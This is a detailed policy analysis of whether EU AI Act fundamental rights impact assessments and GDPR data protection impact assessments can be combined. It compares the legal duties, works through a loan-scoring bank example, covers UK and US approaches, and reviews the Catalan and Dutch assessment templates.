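# Should AI impact assessments be merged with data protection impact assessments?

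## How the two European assessments differ and connect

An impact assessment is a study that an organisation writes before it starts something risky. It sets out what the organisation plans to do, whom the plan could harm and how the organisation will prevent that harm. In the European Union, organisations that use artificial intelligence on personal data increasingly have to write two for the same system. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will also require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The two assessments overlap a good deal.

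"Merging" the assessments can mean writing one document that holds everything both laws require, or running one process in which a single team collects the facts once and then produces whatever paperwork each law calls for. It can also mean replacing the two legal duties with one, which only legislators can do. Most of the debate concerns the document and the process. Either is usually called an integrated assessment, and both duties stay in force under it. Keeping these meanings separate helps because a team can share all of its fact-finding and still have to file two documents.

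### The data protection impact assessment

The DPIA duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 35 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the formal name of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a DPIA before it starts any type of processing that is likely to create a "high risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons". Three situations always count:

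- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of criminal records or of specially protected data, such as health data
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

Data protection authorities, the independent regulators that enforce privacy law, publish lists of further cases.

In the document, the controller must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects (the people whose data it processes), and set out the measures it plans against those risks. The words "at least" matter for merging because they let a controller add material that another law requires.

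Article 35 also regulates how the controller carries out the assessment. A controller that has a data protection officer, its designated adviser on privacy law, must seek that officer's advice. It must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion. If the risk changes, the controller must review whether the processing still matches the assessment.

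Controllers do not have to send every finished DPIA to a regulator, but Article 36 requires them to consult the data protection authority before processing starts if the DPIA shows that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read literally, that would cover nearly every DPIA, because a high risk before mitigation is the reason for writing one. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes a narrower view in its *Prior Consultation* guidance, under which controllers must consult when they cannot deal with the risks they have found and high risks remain. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice. It can also use its enforcement powers, which include limiting the processing.

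### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The deployer is responsible for the FRIA, but only some deployers of high-risk AI systems, the categories that carry strict duties under the Act, must carry one out. The current text of *Article 27*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a FRIA from public bodies, and from private companies that provide public services, for all the high-risk uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. These uses include recruitment, education and access to welfare benefits. Any deployer must also carry out a FRIA if it uses AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

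An ordinary company that screens job applicants with AI is therefore using a high-risk system and will usually have to carry out a DPIA, but it is not required to carry out a FRIA, so it does not have two assessments to merge. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, counts this limited scope among the defects of Article 27, along with its minimal procedural safeguards.

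Article 27(1) sets six contents:

- (a) the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
- (b) how long and how often the deployer intends to use it
- (c) the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people and groups, in light of the information the provider has supplied
- (e) how the deployer will carry out human oversight, following the provider's instructions for use
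- (f) what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain

The duty applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six items has changed.

After finishing the assessment, the deployer must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act's rules on AI systems. It must use an official template, which is still a draft according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Article 27 does not set a waiting period or require the authority to respond, so this step is much less demanding than prior consultation under the GDPR, although far more deployers will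 have to take it.

The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The Omnibus also exempts systems on the market or in service before the new date from the Act's rules unless their design later changes significantly. Under recital 39, the exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends on 2 August 2030. A private lender could apparently use an unchanged scoring model for years without a FRIA, even though its DPIA duty already applies.

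### The two side by side

| | DPIA (GDPR Articles 35 and 36) | FRIA (AI Act Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | First use of a high-risk AI system in one of the categories above |
| Responsible party | Controller | Deployer, if it is a public body, provides public services, or uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
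| People covered | Data subjects at a minimum, with some regard to others | All categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect |
| Contents | Description, necessity and proportionality, risks, measures | Process, duration and frequency, people affected, risks of harm, human oversight, response and complaints |
| Recipient | Data protection authority, only if high risk remains | Market surveillance authority, with a narrow exemption for certain emergency authorisations |
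| Maximum penalty | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | No general EU-wide figure; national law sets the penalty |

The common claim that a DPIA protects only data subjects (see the row on people covered) is about half right. Under Article 35(1), the trigger is a risk to "natural persons", which means anyone. The minimum contents are narrower, because Article 35(7)(c) requires an assessment only of the risks to "data subjects". But the next item, on measures, requires the controller to take into account the rights and interests of data subjects "and other persons concerned". Article 35 therefore clearly allows a controller to consider a data subject's family, although a controller that considers only data subjects can argue that it has met the minimum for the risk assessment.

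The two assessments differ in two ways. A DPIA under Article 35 of the GDPR covers only risks that come from processing personal data, whereas a FRIA under Article 27 of the AI Act covers harm from the use of the system, however it arises. Article 27 also expressly includes groups, which Article 35 does not mention. A DPIA still covers more than privacy, because the "rights and freedoms" in Article 35 include protection from discrimination and much else.

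Article 99 of the AI Act does not list Article 27, which requires the FRIA, among the provisions whose breach can bring deployers a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. In the amended text, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, that fine applies to deployers that breach their duties under Article 26 or the transparency rules of Article 50. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so a deployer that skips its FRIA may well be fined, but the amount will depend on the country.

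The European Union's Omnibus makes an exception for systems directly supervised by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act. For these systems, a breach of any applicable provision can bring the €15 million or 3% fine. The exception will affect few deployers, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

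The GDPR is simpler because Article 83 sets one ceiling on fines for breaches of Articles 25 to 39, which include the rules on DPIAs and prior consultation. Under both laws, each country decides whether and how far public bodies can be fined. This matters more for the FRIA because public bodies are among the main deployers that must do one. An organisation short of staff has a fairly clear incentive to do the DPIA properly and the FRIA quickly.

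### How much of a DPIA a deployer can reuse

Article 27(4) of the AI Act links the two assessments, and the Omnibus has rewritten it. Under the 2024 wording, which the European Commission's *Article 27* page preserves, if a DPIA already met any of the FRIA obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" that DPIA. This could be read as allowing a short supplement with only the missing parts, or as requiring a full assessment alongside the DPIA. The DPIA was not enough by itself on either reading, because a FRIA still had to be written.

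The new Article 27(4) removes the phrase "shall complement". If a DPIA already meets any of the obligations, the deployer "may" cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy them into it. Article 27(5) now requires the official template to allow both methods. The first three paragraphs of Article 27 are unchanged. The Omnibus's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the legal provisions, give no reason for the new wording. In practice, the new wording makes reuse optional and specifies how to do it.

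The new wording still does not make a DPIA sufficient. If the DPIA meets two of the six obligations, the deployer can reuse the material for those two but must write new material for the other four. The permission also applies "when conducting" the FRIA, so it presupposes that the deployer is conducting one. The deployer must also still submit a completed template to the market surveillance authority, and keeping a DPIA in the controller's own files does not fulfil that duty.

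Other parts of the same Omnibus support the same conclusion. The new Article 42(3) provides that certain AI systems that satisfy the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's own cybersecurity requirements. The new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit some AI Act duties for products where sector-specific law protects people equally well, but only those in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which leaves out the FRIA. Legislators clearly knew how to let compliance with one law count under another, but they did not do so when they amended Article 27(4) in the same act.

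A FRIA also cannot replace a DPIA. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two provisions on using personal data for correcting bias and for supervised testing. Merging in the third sense, replacing the two duties with one, would therefore require new legislation. Deployers can already lawfully use one process for both assessments, and one working document if they can produce from it a FRIA in the form of the template. The planned joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act may settle details, but they cannot remove a duty that legislation imposes.

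### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank buys a new scoring model from a software company in 2028 and uses it to assess applicants for consumer loans. A loan officer sees the score and decides. The bank is both controller and deployer, and the software company is the provider. The bank must do a DPIA because it systematically evaluates people by automated means and relies on the result for decisions that seriously affect them. It must also do a FRIA because credit scoring is one of the uses that require one from private companies.

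The marks below assume a DPIA that contains only what Article 35(7) requires. They are judgments based on the wording of the two laws, and a regulator might well change one or two.

| FRIA item | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Processes | Met | The DPIA already describes how applications come in, how the model produces a score and what the bank uses it for. The bank need only check that this matches the provider's intended purpose. |
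| (b) Duration and frequency | New | Article 35(7) has no such item. How long the bank keeps data is a different matter from how long it will run the model. The gap takes minutes to fill. |
| (c) People and groups affected | Partly met | The DPIA covers applicants and guarantors, whose data the bank holds. It need not identify groups, or people outside the data such as an applicant's children. |
| (d) Risks of harm | Partly met | The DPIA assesses risks to applicants, including unfair refusal. The bank must add harm to the other people and groups under (c), and take account of what the provider has disclosed about the model. |
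| (e) Human oversight | Partly met | The DPIA probably lists review by a loan officer as a safeguard. It need not show how the bank follows the provider's instructions on oversight. |
| (f) Response and complaints | Partly met | The DPIA sets out measures to address risks. It need not say who suspends the model after something goes wrong, or where a refused applicant can complain. |

Most of the extra work is in (c) and (d). If the model gives low scores to people with short credit histories, a competent DPIA would probably pick up the risk that the bank wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant who has recently moved to the country. For the FRIA, the bank has to consider recent immigrants as a group and check what the software company has disclosed about the model's accuracy for that group. It should also consider how a refusal affects the applicant's household, which may have to go without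 a car or a roof repair. This takes different evidence, and probably a team member who knows more about lending and discrimination than about data protection.

If the bank wrote only the FRIA, it would also lose the DPIA's test of necessity and proportionality, which has no equivalent in Article 27. The DPIA requires the bank to justify, for instance, why it needs two years of current-account transactions to decide on a small loan. In a FRIA, it could describe the likely harms, the oversight and the complaints desk without defending that choice. Article 27 also does not require the bank to ask for its data protection officer's advice or applicants' views.

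The two assessments also go to different regulators. The bank sends its FRIA to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the national financial supervisor. The data protection authority receives the DPIA only if high risks remain or if it asks. One team could complete both assessments in a single file, but that file would have to satisfy two regulators with different expertise.

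## What regulators and laws outside the EU allow

EU regulators have so far only hinted that they will accept an AI impact assessment and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in one file. The UK's regulator asks controllers to cover many AI harms in the DPIA, and several US states let an assessment written for one law count under another. These positions are evidence of what the law permits, but not of whether merging works, because a regulator can accept a combined document that misses serious harms.

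### The EU's unfinished guidance

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data protection authorities agree common guidance, is writing joint guidelines with the European Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. At a Dublin conference in June 2026, EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė said the guidelines could let organisations cover a FRIA and a DPIA in one document, according to *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026). She added that an organisation that needs a FRIA "most likely" needs a DPIA too, but that "the reverse isn't necessarily true".

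That second remark fits the wording of the two laws. Most uses that require a FRIA score or sort individuals, which is hard to do without personal data and usually risky enough to require a DPIA. But a hospital that moves its patient records to a new database may need a DPIA without using any AI. A sensible combined form would therefore start with the DPIA and add an AI section that many projects can skip.

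Roccia also reports a practical difficulty from the session, which is that DPIAs are "more horizontal" while FRIAs concern specific cases. Article 35 of the GDPR allows one DPIA to cover a set of similar processing operations. For example, a city might write one DPIA for its benefits administration and then use two AI systems there, one to flag possible fraud and one to rank applications by urgency. The people at risk and the likely errors differ between the two systems, so the city would probably need a separate FRIA part for each.

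Deployers should not rely heavily on a conference remark about what guidelines "could" permit. The session's slides, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* (Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia), list the two assessments as a topic for the guidelines but give no position on combining them.

The guidelines are also late. The EDPB had already begun work on them by November 2024, according to JD Supra (2024). In a December 2024 statement, which Pažereckaitė and colleagues quote, it called for clarity on the "substantive and regulatory enforcement interplay" between the GDPR and other EU digital laws, particularly the AI Act. The expected date then kept moving:

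- In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, expected the guidelines by early 2026, as Andrews (2025), in *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*, reported.
- In March 2026 an EU official said that the guidelines would not wait for pending changes to the two laws, and that a draft for public consultation would follow in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*.
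- In June 2026 Roccia wrote that a draft could come soon and that the final version could follow by the end of the year.

No draft appears to have come out by early December 2026. Pliauškaitė's 3 December review of November's EU digital policy, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, covers several new proposals and consultations but no such draft. Final guidelines now look very unlikely by the end of the year, since the public consultation has not happened yet. Deployers already designing their forms have no official advice on this point.

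The EDPB has finished guidelines on a similar overlap, between the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights. If a platform identifies such risks, a DPIA is "likely to be mandatory", according to *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The EDPB thus treats an assessment under another law as a sign that a DPIA is due, not as a replacement for one. It will probably treat the FRIA the same way, but that would still allow a shared document for both assessments.

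### What the January 2026 joint opinion adds

*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), an earlier opinion on the Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, does not discuss either assessment. It supports a lighter administrative burden as long as the protection of fundamental rights does not fall. That condition is compatible with a combined document, but it would count against one that left out harms the separate assessments would have covered.

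Article 77 of the AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, including data protection authorities, request documentation that organisations produce to comply with the Act. The Commission proposed routing these requests through market surveillance authorities. In the opinion, the EDPB and EDPS welcomed a single contact point but wanted it to pass requests on without judging whether they were necessary. They also asked for confirmation that data protection authorities would keep their power under the GDPR to obtain information directly from controllers.

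A data protection authority that investigates a lender can ask for its DPIA, and if the FRIA is in the same file, the authority will probably read that too. An admission in the FRIA that the model performs badly for recent immigrants could then become evidence in a privacy case, so a cautious legal department might write less. Keeping the FRIA in a separate file offers only limited protection, because the authority can ask for it as well.

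### National guidance and a changing GDPR

National authorities have mostly addressed the DPIA. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, presumes in its 2024 guidance on AI that a high-risk system under the AI Act needs a DPIA if it involves personal data. It asks controllers to consider harms beyond leaks and excessive collection, such as automated discrimination, false content about real people and staff trusting a system's output too readily. A French controller that follows this advice will already have material for the FRIA's section on risks. Catalonia's authority, however, has published a model for the FRIA itself.

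The AI Act also supports sharing information in the other direction. Article 26(9) requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the information the provider gives them, such as the system's accuracy and known limitations, when they carry out a DPIA. The bank in the earlier example therefore needs the software company's disclosures for both assessments, and having two teams request and study them separately would make little sense.

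The DPIA may also change. The Commission has proposed a second omnibus law that would amend the GDPR and introduce a common EU template and method for DPIAs. The proposal was still in the legislative process in late October 2026, according to Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*. The EDPB already had a DPIA template on the agenda of its March 2026 plenary. An organisation that designs a combined form today will probably need to revise both the AI and data protection parts.

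### The UK puts AI harms into the DPIA

The UK kept the GDPR's DPIA duty after leaving the EU and has no equivalent of Article 27 of the EU's AI Act. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which is becoming the Information Commission, has instead made the DPIA the main assessment for AI that uses personal data. The ICO expects the great majority of such uses to require a DPIA, according to the March 2023 version of its *Guidance on AI and data protection*.

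The ICO asks controllers to explain why they are using AI at all and to show that they have considered less risky alternatives, as well as listing data and security measures. They should also describe how far people are involved in decisions and record trade-offs, for example when a more accurate model needs more personal data. For a complex system, the ICO suggests keeping two versions of the assessment, a technical one for specialists and a simpler one for everyone else.

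The ICO also asks controllers to consider two kinds of harm that have little to do with secrecy. "Allocative" harms arise when a system distributes goods or opportunities, so that someone loses a job, a loan or, in extreme cases, their liberty. "Representational" harms arise when a system reinforces a group's low standing, for instance by stereotyping its members or leaving them out. A recruitment tool could cause both if it ranks women lower for engineering jobs and shows them mostly adverts for secretarial work. These categories bring the UK's DPIA close to items (c) and (d) of the FRIA, although the ICO's guidance is advice on how to comply and does not have the force of statute.

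The approach has two limits. First, an organisation must do a DPIA only if it processes personal data, so a system that allocates bus routes or police patrols from anonymous statistics could harm a neighbourhood without requiring one. Second, other legal duties still apply even when a DPIA is broad. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case about live facial recognition in public places, the Court of Appeal found the police force's DPIA deficient. It also found that the force had breached its separate duty as a public body to consider equality, because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. A single document could have covered both data protection and equality, but the court would still have tested it against both laws.

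The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's rules on automated decisions but kept the DPIA. An earlier bill, which lapsed before the 2024 election, would have replaced the DPIA with a lighter assessment. The UK regulator, the ICO, put its AI guidance under review after the 2025 Act passed, so controllers should check the current version before copying its headings into a form. Jameson's *Mind the gap* describes the expectations the ICO set out in October 2026 for companies that build generative AI, on subjects such as transparency and people's rights over their data. A lender or employer that only uses such a model still has to work out its own DPIA.

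### How US equivalence clauses work

The US has no general federal privacy law, so a company that operates in several states may have to complete a similar assessment for each. To head off complaints about duplicate paperwork, state legislators added equivalence clauses, which let an assessment made under one law count under another if it is similar enough.

Under such a clause, a company that has completed an assessment for one law compares it with the assessment a second law requires. If the two are close enough, the company does not need to write another. If they are not, it must add what is missing or start again, depending on the law. The company makes the comparison itself, and a regulator may check it later.

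The clauses in California's privacy regulations, Colorado's 2024 AI Act and Virginia's privacy law differ in how close the match has to be:

| | California privacy regulations | Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The other assessment must contain all the information that California requires | "Reasonably similar in scope and effect" | "Reasonably comparable scope and effect" |
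| If the assessment falls short | The business adds the missing information | The clause provides no way to top it up | The clause provides no way to top it up |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026; assessments of activities already under way are due by 31 December 2027 | Originally due to apply from 1 February 2026; postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026 | In force since 1 January 2023, for processing that began after that date |

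The Colorado column describes the act as legislators passed it, which may differ from current law. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 with open reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect. Companies should check what remains of the assessment duty before relying on the clause. The clause is still a useful drafting example because it is the only one of the three that belongs to an AI law and could accept a privacy assessment in place of an AI impact assessment.

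California's test is the strictest but also the easiest to apply, because a business can check the required contents one by one and add whatever is missing. Colorado's test, "reasonably similar in scope and effect," requires a judgment about the whole document, and the act does not define the phrase. Colorado's separate privacy regulations are better because, although they use the same similarity test for assessments made under other jurisdictions' laws, they allow a company to submit an insufficient assessment with a supplement.

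A large property company might use software to reject rental applicants in all three states, with no employee reviewing the decisions. If it wrote the California assessment first, that document would describe the purpose, the data, the software's logic, the benefits, the harms to applicants' privacy and the safeguards. The same document would very likely satisfy Virginia's law, which mainly requires the company to weigh benefits against risks to consumers, taking safeguards into account.

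Colorado's 2024 act would be harder to satisfy. It focuses on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats protected groups, and the deployer must analyse whether its system creates a foreseeable risk of such discrimination. The deployer must also record how it measures performance, what limitations it knows of and how it monitors the system after launch. California's regulations mention discrimination among the harms that a business may consider, so a business could comply there with fairly little analysis of it. If the company had never compared rejection rates between ethnic groups, even a long California assessment would arguably differ in scope from the one Colorado requires.

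A company could offer its European DPIA in Virginia, because Virginia's clause accepts assessments made under "other laws or regulations". The two European laws have no matching clause, so the company could not offer its Virginia assessment in Europe.

### Complementing, extending or accepting an equivalent

Critics of merging worry that a privacy assessment may cover little of the harm AI can cause. For example, a competent privacy assessment might never examine how an organisation's system treats different ethnic groups. The three approaches address this problem differently.

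In the EU, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can complement the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). If the DPIA doesn't analyze affected groups and risks of harm, the deployer still has to complete the FRIA's items on them before filing the form. It could answer poorly, but it could hardly overlook the question. The weakness is that most private employers do not have to write a FRIA.

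In the UK, the same omission would go against the regulator's advice on what a DPIA should cover. The UK approach covers many more organisations than Article 27, including the private employer, and involves only one document. But the controller normally does not share its DPIA, so the regulator may learn of the omission only after somebody complains.

In a US state with a loose similarity test, the company could decide that its assessment was close enough and do no further work. California requires businesses to tell its privacy agency how many assessments they have done, and a senior manager must vouch for them, but the agency sees the assessments themselves only on request. An equivalence clause therefore saves the most work but also relies most on the company's own judgment. California reduces the risk of misjudgment by requiring companies to add every missing item, so its clause is the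 closest of the three US clauses to the EU's method.

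## What combined templates and tools show when tried

There is still no EU-level guidance on combined assessments, but several groups have built tools for them. The tools' designs show fairly clearly which parts of a DPIA and a FRIA fit together. They are much weaker evidence of whether a combined assessment catches the harms that two separate ones would, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two approaches on the same system.

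### Matching the two assessments item by item

In *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, Pandit and Rintamäki (2024) compared the information that the two assessments require, using the text of the GDPR and the AI Act and the official guidance on DPIAs. They listed 18 items for the DPIA, such as the purposes, the categories of data and the degree of automation. They sorted the FRIA's information into six groups: the system's intended purpose, the people and organisations involved, the data, the deployment, the system's origins, and its operation, including its logic and expected outputs.

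| Where the item belongs | What Pandit and Rintamäki put there |
|---|---|
| Both assessments | Purposes, personal data, people subject to the system, operations, scale, location, profiling and automated decisions, data quality, safeguards |
| DPIA only | The legal basis for using personal data |
| FRIA only | Non-personal data, use of data in training and validation, user interfaces, the system's origins, planned changes to it |

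The two assessments share many elements, and the overlap will come up often. In earlier work, Pandit and Rintamäki found that 22 of the 25 high-risk conditions in Annex III of the AI Act require a DPIA, and that the other three can require one in some circumstances.

They also point out that each assessment can reuse material from the other. A description of how an AI system explains its outputs belongs in the FRIA, but a controller can also cite it in the DPIA as a safeguard for people subject to automated decisions. A team working on both assessments at once would write that description once, while a team that finishes the DPIA first might have to revise the DPIA later.

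The alignment probably overstates the extra work for deployers in one respect. Pandit and Rintamäki supplement Article 27's short text with items from other parts of the AI Act, including the technical documentation that providers must write. The bank in the earlier example did not build its scoring model and has no record of how the software company labelled the training data. Article 27 requires the bank only to take account of what the provider has disclosed.

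The alignment also overstates the overlap, because two items can share a label and still need different answers. Both assessments cover "people", but the bank's DPIA can stop at applicants and guarantors, while its FRIA has to include their households. Pandit and Rintamäki also treat necessity and proportionality as common to both assessments. They concede that the AI Act does not directly use those terms for this purpose, and they derive the test from the system's intended purpose. But a bank could describe its lending process "in line with" that purpose without justifying the use of AI, so a designer who relied on this reading might wrongly drop the DPIA's test as a duplicate.

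Pandit and Rintamäki left a more detailed alignment to future work, and they did not try theirs on a finished DPIA. Their alignment is a good list of what to collect once for both assessments, but any estimate of the hours this would save is still a guess.

### The Catalan model rates each right separately

In January 2025, Catalonia's data protection authority (APDCAT) presented a model for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) to the Catalan parliament and described it as the first in Europe to have been applied to specific cases. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Politecnico di Torino, led the working group. He had already set out the elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

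The method takes one right at a time. For non-discrimination, the bank's team would work roughly as follows:

1. It judges how probable it is that the model wrongly gives recent immigrants low scores, and how many people this could affect. Together these give the likelihood of harm.
2. It judges how grave a wrongful refusal is, and how much effort an applicant would need to overcome and reverse it. Together these give the severity.
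3. It combines likelihood and severity into an overall risk for that right.
4. It plans measures against the risk and then rates the risk again.

The team then repeats this for privacy, consumer protection and any other right that the system could affect.

Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the working group tried the model on four real cases. The Politecnico di Torino said the cases showed that organisations could streamline the procedure by avoiding long checklists. Mantelero wrote the model with people from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, the University of Barcelona, the bank CaixaBank and the town council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat, according to the Croatian edition, *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, by Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025).

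The four cases cover a decent range of organisations, which makes the model more credible than an untested form. But these organisations volunteered staff to help design the method, and an overstretched town council that just downloads it may find it harder to use. The cases also tested a FRIA alone. They are evidence that a dedicated rights assessment can be fairly short, which slightly weakens the argument for merging, since much of that argument rests on saving work.

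### What an average would hide

Mantelero has since adapted the approach for researchers who apply for EU funding, in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), a note for the European Commission's research department. The note is advice for ethics reviews and "does not constitute official EU guidance". Researchers using its method rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains that they do not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

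Suppose the bank did use numbers, from 1 for low to 4 for very high, and rated discrimination at 4 and three other rights at 1. The average would be 1.75, which is below medium. If the bank were more thorough and added six more rights with a low risk, the average would fall to 1.3 and the model would look safer, although nothing had changed for the immigrants it wrongly rejects.

A merged assessment makes this worse. A DPIA covers many matters that a competent bank handles well, such as encryption, retention periods and access requests. If a combined form produced one overall score, good marks on those would offset a serious discrimination problem. A combined form therefore needs a separate result for each right, and a single very high risk rating should stop the project until the bank deals with that risk.

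In the note, Mantelero also argues that when people assess other rights through a DPIA, they end up justifying the decision in data protection categories, which "largely obscures the rationale" where those other rights are concerned. For example, the bank might record that its data on recent immigrants are accurate and up to date and consider the matter closed, even though the unfairness comes from what the model infers from a short credit history.

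This is a strong argument against extending a DPIA to cover everything, but a weaker one against a combined document in which the team has to rate discrimination under its own heading.

APDCAT turned its model into free desktop software in October 2026. Rijo reports that the user describes the system, selects the affected rights, enters four ratings for each and adds measures, and the software then recalculates the risk. It exports the result as a PDF or Word file. The software runs entirely on the user's computer, which should make organisations more willing to enter frank assessments. The main limitation, which APDCAT acknowledges, is that the results depend on what the organisation enters. For example, a bank can choose "low" without ever having compared refusal rates between groups.

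The software covers only the FRIA. APDCAT already had an application for DPIAs (APDCAT, 2025), so even the regulator that has done the most to join the two assessments currently offers separate programs for them.

### A 64-page combined form

APDCAT said in 2025 that it was also working on an integrated model. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* on DPD en xarxa, a Catalan website for data protection officers, fits this description, but its opening pages give no issuer or date. APDCAT is probably the source, because the template's risk tables follow the same steps as the authority's FRIA model, but this similarity does not show that the authority formally approved the template.

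The template starts with a project description that serves both assessments. The user states whether the project involves personal data and AI, what stage the system has reached, and whether it could affect the rights of the people concerned "or third parties". Another question is whether less intrusive methods, such as synthetic data, could achieve the same results. This question is a useful addition because it applies a simple necessity test to the AI project at the start, and Article 27 has no such test.

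After the description, the two assessments separate. The user checks whether the law requires a DPIA and then, under another heading, whether it requires a FRIA. This suits the many projects that need only a DPIA. Each assessment then has its own analysis:

| Part of the template | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Shared description of the project | 10 pages |
| Tests of whether each assessment is necessary | 7 pages |
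| DPIA | 40 pages |
| FRIA | 5 pages |

Only about a sixth of the template is shared, so it is closer to two assessments with a common introduction than to a merged one. That seems sensible, because assessors could overlook other rights if these were placed among data protection categories.

The imbalance between the DPIA and the FRIA is more worrying. Page counts exaggerate it, because about 18 of the DPIA's pages deal with data security, and a team that fills in the FRIA's tables for each right will need more than five pages. Still, a team would reach the FRIA on page 60, after dozens of questions about data, and might well rush it. Putting the FRIA before the data security questions would have no drawback.

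The template's index also lists no final part that combines the two sets of results. This is a missed opportunity, because measures that reduce one risk can increase another. For example, the bank may need data on applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group. Collecting this data reduces the risk of discrimination but increases the risk to privacy. Two separate teams could easily make contradictory recommendations, which a combined assessment should resolve.

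*AI in the public sector*, by the Dutch consultancy ICTRecht, proposes a closer merger. The team first writes a joint description and maps both data subjects and wider groups. It then uses a checklist to cover every requirement of both laws, carries out a combined risk analysis, and draws up a single set of measures. The single set of measures would deal with the bank's dilemma over ethnic data, but the combined risk analysis is riskier, for the reasons Mantelero gives. A better design would probably combine the Catalan template's separate ratings with ICTRecht's single set of measures. Neither proposal seems to have been tested in a published trial.

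### The two official forms do not match

Organisations in the EU will soon have an official form for each assessment. In March 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft form for the DPIA, and in November the Commission published one for the FRIA.

| | EDPB's draft DPIA template | Commission's draft FRIA template |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Closed on 9 June 2026 | Open until 15 January 2027 |
| Use | Voluntary | Compulsory for deployers that must carry out a FRIA |
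| Structure | Description, legal analysis, necessity and proportionality, risks, measures, decision | The six items of Article 27(1) |
| Link to the other assessment | None | The AI Act requires it to allow references to a DPIA or copied parts of one |

The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has no field for AI systems. Its closest equivalents are tick-boxes for the reasons to carry out a DPIA, which include scoring people, automated decisions and innovative technology, and a row for safeguards on fully automated decisions. The accompanying *Explainer* (2026) does not mention the AI Act or the FRIA either. This is surprising because the EDPB was writing guidelines on the overlap at the time.

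The template also has no field for people who are not data subjects. Its risk tables cover only "data subjects' rights and freedoms", even though Article 35 requires a controller's measures to take account of "other persons concerned". The proportionality field makes this gap worse because the controller compares the benefits of the processing "for the data subject and collectively" with the impact on data subjects alone. The bank could count cheaper credit for all its customers as a benefit while leaving out the harm to a rejected applicant's children.

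A deployer could still reuse much of this template in a FRIA. It has fields for the launch date, the end date and how often or how long the processing affects each person. These would largely complete the bank's FRIA item on duration and frequency, which a bare-minimum DPIA would leave blank. The template also separates harms that occur when everything works as planned from those caused by errors or attacks. This matters for AI because a scoring model can treat a group unfairly without any malfunction or security breach.

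Controllers can add what the EDPB's template lacks. According to the EDPB, they can use any method of risk analysis, and the template records only the minimum they should always document. The template is not mandatory, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB seeks comment on its DPIA template*. The EDPB says on its consultation page that, after the consultation, each national authority will adopt the template either as its only one or as a "meta-template" with which national forms must be compatible. A combined form like the Catalan one could remain in use under the second option if its DPIA part contains the same information.

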